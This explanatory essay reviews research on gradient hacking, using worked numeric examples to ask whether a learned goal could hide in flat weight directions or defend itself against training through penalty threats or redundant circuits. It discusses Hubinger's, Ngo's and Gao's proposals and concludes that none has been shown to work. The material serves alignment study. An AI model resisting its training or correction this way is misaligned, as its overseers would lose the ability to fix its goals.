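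None of these studies compared conditional behaviours that lie in flat directions with similar ones in steeper directions to see whether those in flat directions last longer under the same training. Such a direct test would first have to find the weight directions that control each behaviour and measure the gradient and curvature along them on the post-training data.

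## Whether a learned drive could place itself in a flat direction

None of the behaviours that outlasted post-training needed the network to protect them. The dropped spellings survived in Luo and colleagues' models because the fine-tuning text put no consistent pressure on the models' understanding of them. This is passive survival, where something stays in the weights because training doesn't act on it. In self-defence, the network's own computation prevents a change that training would otherwise have made to the goal.

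One way to tell a defended goal from one that survives because it lies in a flat direction is to check whether a different value would have survived equally well. A network that defended a goal would keep one particular value and restore it after a disturbance, whereas any value along a flat direction survives and none is restored. In the three-weight model, for example, training without the third feature preserves w₃ = 5, w₃ = −5 and w₃ = 0 alike.

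### The entry problem

Gradient descent does not move weights along a direction with no gradient, so it can neither erase what is stored there nor add anything. If w₃ starts at 0 and no training input uses it, it stays at 0, even if a value of 5 would serve some goal elsewhere in the network. The same is true of whole circuits. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* points out that training on a prompt mostly reinforces the circuits that the prompt activates, so training neither corrects nor reinforces a circuit that stays inactive.

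A drive can't use the gradient to move itself into a flat direction. To copy information from w₁ to w₃, training would have to change w₃, which it does only while w₃ affects the loss on some training input and so isn't a flat direction.

The contents have to come from somewhere else, and an earlier phase of training, when the direction was not yet flat, is a much better source of organised content than initialisation, noise or the optimiser. Initial weights are random, and in the earlier example the chance that ten of them encoded something specific was one in 10¹⁰. Noise from small batches moves weights only where individual examples have a slope, and because it is random, it tends to blur what is already there. Adam can shift a flat combination of weights as a side effect of fitting other data, but the shift isn't selected for its effect on unseen inputs.

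### How a change of data makes a direction flat

Suppose developers first train the three-weight model on three inputs: (1, 0, 0) with the correct answer 2, (0, 1, 0) with −1, and (0, 0, 1) with 5. They then drop the third input and change the other two answers to −2 and 3. The loss on each example is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The table shows the weights after 200 steps of the first phase and 100 of the second.

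| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Output on (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first phase | 2.00 | −1.00 | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| After the second phase | −1.98 | 2.98 | 4.99 | 4.99 |

The second phase reverses the model's answers on both remaining inputs and leaves the third unchanged. The developers' change to the data reduced the curvature along w₃ from ⅓ in the first phase to 0 in the second. The model does not represent or prepare for that change. The value left in w₃ is not random, however, since 5 is the answer that the first phase taught.

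Less of the old information survives if the new inputs overlap with the old one. Suppose the second phase uses (0, 1, 1) instead of (0, 1, 0), and the correct output is 0. The model initially outputs 4, the sum of the weights −1 and 5. The loss has the same slope with respect to both weights, so training lowers each by 2, and the output on (0, 0, 1) drops from 5 to 3. In a real network, where many abilities share weights, training would probably damage most old information partly in this way.

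To place itself in a flat direction this way, a drive would have to cause the change in data. It cannot do this when the dataset is fixed. In reinforcement learning, however, a policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) influences which situations its training covers, and therefore which directions are flat.

### The use problem

A drive in a flat direction gets a gradient again once it affects training outputs. Leo Gao ran into this problem when he and others tried to build a gradient hacker by hand, as he describes in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021). He notes that multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero easily protects it from updates, but that the subnetwork then can't affect anything else during training.

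A learned drive's influence on the output trades off against how long it survives training. Here, a weight's influence on an input means how much the output changes when the weight increases by 1. In a linear model trained on half the squared error, the curvature along a weight is the average of its squared influence over the training data. Halving the influence on every input therefore cuts the curvature to a quarter and makes erasure four times slower.

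A drive that acts only on rare inputs can have a far larger effect when it acts than one that acts on every input, even if training would erase both equally slowly. A weight with an influence of 0.001 on every input has a curvature of one millionth, and so does a weight with an influence of 1 on one input in a million and none on the rest. Training would therefore erase the two weights at the same rate. If both have a value of 5, the first shifts every answer by 0.005, while the second shifts one answer in a million by 5.

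A weight can also have no gradient even though it affects training outputs, if its effect has saturated. Suppose a neuron's output is capped at 1 and its incoming signal is 5 on every training input. Small changes to the signal don't change the output, so the incoming weights have no gradient, although switching the neuron off would change every answer. But the outgoing weight does have a gradient. If the neuron adds 2 to every answer and this makes the answers wrong, training shrinks the outgoing weight towards zero, until the incoming weights no longer affect the answers.

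### What could be there

Inputs that never occur in training leave the most room, but mostly for leftovers like those behind the digit classifier's guesses about white noise.

The agent that walks to a corner of a grid shows how a leftover from random initialization could still matter. Training maintains the agent's planning but may put no pressure on its long-range aim. Picking one of four corners takes only two bits, and every value of those bits gives a complete aim, so random initial weights would be enough to make the choice. A whole circuit would not have to arise by accident, which is unlikely, because training would have built everything except the choice. It is unknown whether trained networks store aims separately enough for this to happen. A random choice would also be as likely to select the corner the developers intended as any other.

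Training on rare inputs can directly produce organised content in a model, as when language models memorise passages. This content is whatever lowers the loss on those inputs, so a drive would arise this way only if it lowered that loss.

Something goal-like would most plausibly end up in a flat direction through a later change in the training data. For example, a model might learn in pre-training to continue the writing of people with many different aims, and post-training might involve only a few of those aims. Behaviours triggered by a cue have survived safety training that did not include the cue, although no one has shown that flatness was the reason. A drive that shaped answers on many subjects would be unlikely to lie in a flat direction, because post-training would keep producing a gradient for it.

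A goal is least likely to be stored in the flat directions that affect later learning. The imbalance between two layers can change how far a correction spreads, but it is a single number for each hidden unit, so it cannot represent a goal. Training also does not tend to set it to a value that would protect one.

### Whether a penalty could defend a goal

A learned goal can defend itself only if some mechanism resists changes to it during training. In his 2019 essay *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger proposed that a network could do this by failing badly if its objective changed. He argued that the network would never actually have to fail, because this conditional failure would create a ridge in the loss landscape that steers gradient descent away from changing the objective.

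A distant ridge in the loss doesn't affect the gradient. Where the loss is smooth and has a slope with respect to a weight, a tiny change to that weight in one direction raises the loss, and an equally tiny change in the other direction lowers it. No mechanism can make both changes raise the loss while the slope remains.

In a small example, a threat to raise the loss fails to protect the network's objective. Let w represent the objective, currently 3, and let the training loss be (w − 1)². The network also carries a threat of strength c = 10, which adds ½c² to the loss if w falls below 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves to 2.6, 2.28, 2.02 and then 1.82, exactly as it would without the threat. Until the fourth step, the threat does not affect the loss, so c has no gradient. During those steps the threat is a dormant circuit, which training preserves but which cannot influence training.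 Once w crosses 2, c shrinks by 10% per step and falls below 1 within 22 steps, while w continues towards 1. By late 2022, Hubinger no longer endorsed the example.

A penalty that grows gradually does affect the slope. In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects such a penalty to hold the objective roughly where its cost balances the benefit of changing it. Replace the threat with ½k(w − 3)², where k is the strength of the penalty. The slopes cancel at

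w = (2 + 3k)/(2 + k)

With k = 2, w settles near 2, and with k = 18 it settles near 2.8. The network performs badly throughout, and training also changes k. The slope of the loss with respect to k is ½(w − 3)², which is never negative, so gradient descent can weaken the penalty but not strengthen it. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weaker penalty disappears after about 300 steps and the stronger one after about 33,000. A strong penalty could therefore outlast a short training run, but something other than the gradient would have to create it.

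Adam Shimi, who worked with Hubinger on the problem, raised the same difficulty in a review of the 2019 essay. Each update might slightly undermine whatever protects the objective, so lasting protection seems to require a mechanism that corrects itself. He did not think this was enough to dismiss the idea.

Hubinger is most concerned about a deceptive model with an almost perfect loss. In that case, the penalty has to resist only random drift and the built-in biases of training. The example supports him on drift. If the training loss does not depend on w, and noise typically moves w by 0.01, the slope for k is only about 0.00005. Without weight decay, a penalty of strength 18 would last for tens of millions of steps.

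Where this defence works, it makes the loss rise whenever w moves away from 3, which gives curvature to a direction that would otherwise be flat. A goal in a flat direction might survive because changing it does not affect the loss, but a goal protected by this penalty would survive because changing it raises the loss.

### Ngo and Hubinger on steering

In his 2022 essay *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, Ngo allows that a model might steer its training for a while, even if the effects later fade. He says his main disagreement with Hubinger is about whether a model can create new local optima, meaning points from which every small change makes the loss worse. He thinks this unlikely because local optima are rare in landscapes with so many dimensions. Some direction nearly always lowers the loss, and moving that way may well weaken the model's resistance to training.

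Another question is how resistance would start. Ngo observes that when a model first resists, its weights are still close to a region where it did not resist, so training can push it back. A commenter on Hubinger's essay suggests that training would only need to build general problem-solving ability, which lowers the loss, and that a sufficiently capable system would then work out how to resist. Ngo adds that if high-level reasoning and knowledge of the world drive the decision to resist, the weights behind it may be robust enough to outlast the weights that the model is trying to change.

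This would solve the entry problem without flat directions. The weights that support general reasoning affect many training outputs, so they have plenty of gradient, and they would survive because they are useful. Any use of them that raised the loss would still be subject to correction. Whether training could remove the harmful use without damaging the rest depends on how closely the two are connected. Ngo also wonders whether gradient hacking is a helpful category, since he expects the behaviour of advanced models to come increasingly from general reasoning, which training algorithms do not take into account.

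### Attempts to construct a gradient hacker

Gao's attempt started from a network with an honest part that performs the training task and a malicious part that has its own objective. An enforcement mechanism would disturb the honest part's output whenever the malicious part did badly on its objective. Gradient descent could then reduce the disturbance by making the malicious part better at that objective.

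The design works only if training cannot change the hidden objective or the enforcement mechanism. For example, the disturbance might add ½(m − t)² to the loss, where m is the malicious part's answer and t is the target that the hidden objective sets for it. If m starts at 0 and t at 10, the loss has equal and opposite slopes in m and t, so training moves both to 5. Half of the improvement comes from making the objective easier. Gao expected the objective to keep drifting until it became trivial, and expected training to disable the enforcement mechanism.

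He considered several ways to prevent this. Fixed features of the architecture might help, but few architectures have suitable ones. A staircase-shaped function passes information forward while having zero slope almost everywhere, but it isn't clear that a network could learn one or that it would stay stable. It would also be useless in the enforcement mechanism, which has to pass gradients back to the malicious part. Another component might depend on the objective and so hold the objective in place, but that component could equally move it to suit the training task.

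A commenter suggested that a drive could place itself in a flat direction through redundancy. If two copies of a circuit each produce the same effect, changing one weight in one copy makes no difference, so the loss should have a slope near zero for every weight. Gao replied with a short proof. Let C(f₁, f₂) be the output that results from the two copies' signals. For the copies to be protected from gradient updates whenever they agree, C must have zero slope in both arguments at every point where f₁ = f₂. But then C(x, x) has zero slope for every x, so it is constant, and the value the copies agree on cannot affect the output. The commenter objected that the idea did not need a dedicated component to combine the copies, and the two did not resolve the disagreement. The proof also assumes that the copies are protected at every value they might agree on, so it doesn't rule out a saturated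 pair that is protected only near its current value.

Gao's next essay, *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, classifies the possibilities by what happens to the training loss:

| Gao's term | What has to happen | Corresponding kind of flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Training settles at a minimum that also suits the hidden objective | Data-dependent: many minima with equal training loss and different behaviour elsewhere |
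| Nonconvergent | Some shortcoming of the optimiser keeps the network away from a minimum | Nearly flat: training ends before slow movement is complete |
| Nonstationary | The training loss itself changes over time | A direction that becomes flat when the data change |

The third column, which is not Gao's, shows that passive survival can occur in all three cases without any hacking. Gao gives a convergent example in which one minimum has a loss of 0 and another has a loss of 0.1. The second loss is higher because the model there behaves perfectly 99% of the time but does something extremely dangerous the other 1%. He suspects that nothing so extreme happens in practice, but acknowledges that he has no rigorous argument for this.

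One commenter on Hubinger's essay trained a network on handwritten digits to mistake one digit for another, such as a 3 for an 8, while also making the gradients on those digits zero. The commenter hoped the mistake would survive ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning corrected it. The commenter described the experiment informally from memory and had not pursued it very far. Still, the result is what we would expect from the use problem, because the fine-tuning data contained the inputs on which the network misbehaved. A zero slope at one setting of the weights also does not make the surrounding region flat, and updates from the other digits would have moved the network off that setting.

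Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, posed the problem mathematically. They asked for a network that takes its own weights as an input and trains by gradient flow on squared error, along with a dataset and a target setting of the weights. The target must not be the best setting available, and training must return to it from every starting point close enough. The network must also contain internal signals whose average over the dataset equals the gradient of its loss. They would also accept a proof that no such network exists.

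John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed adding a layer to a network with a poor local minimum. The layer would calculate the gradient but have no connection to the output. Another commenter pointed out that the layer's weights would be free to vary, so training would not return them to the target if they were disturbed. Passive survival along a flat direction therefore fails the definition. Wentworth suggested fixing those weights in advance, but Larsen considered a disconnected layer cheating and required a connection. The layer needs the correct answers to calculate the gradient, so once it is connected, gradient descent can pass those answers to the output, and the network leaves the poor minimum.

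James Payor jokingly suggested a network whose weights are all zero, which blocks nearly all gradients. Larsen answered that a small disturbance would not die away there either. Stephen Fowler questioned the definition. He thought that a real gradient hacker would have only partial information about its own weights, and that the definition should let training return to any setting of the weights that computes the same function. The latter would allow movement along symmetry directions, which does not change the network's present behaviour. No one in the discussion produced an accepted construction or a proof that one is impossible.

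In line with these failures, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) argues from research on tamper resistance that current language models would find it hard to resist supervised fine-tuning meant to bring out hidden abilities.
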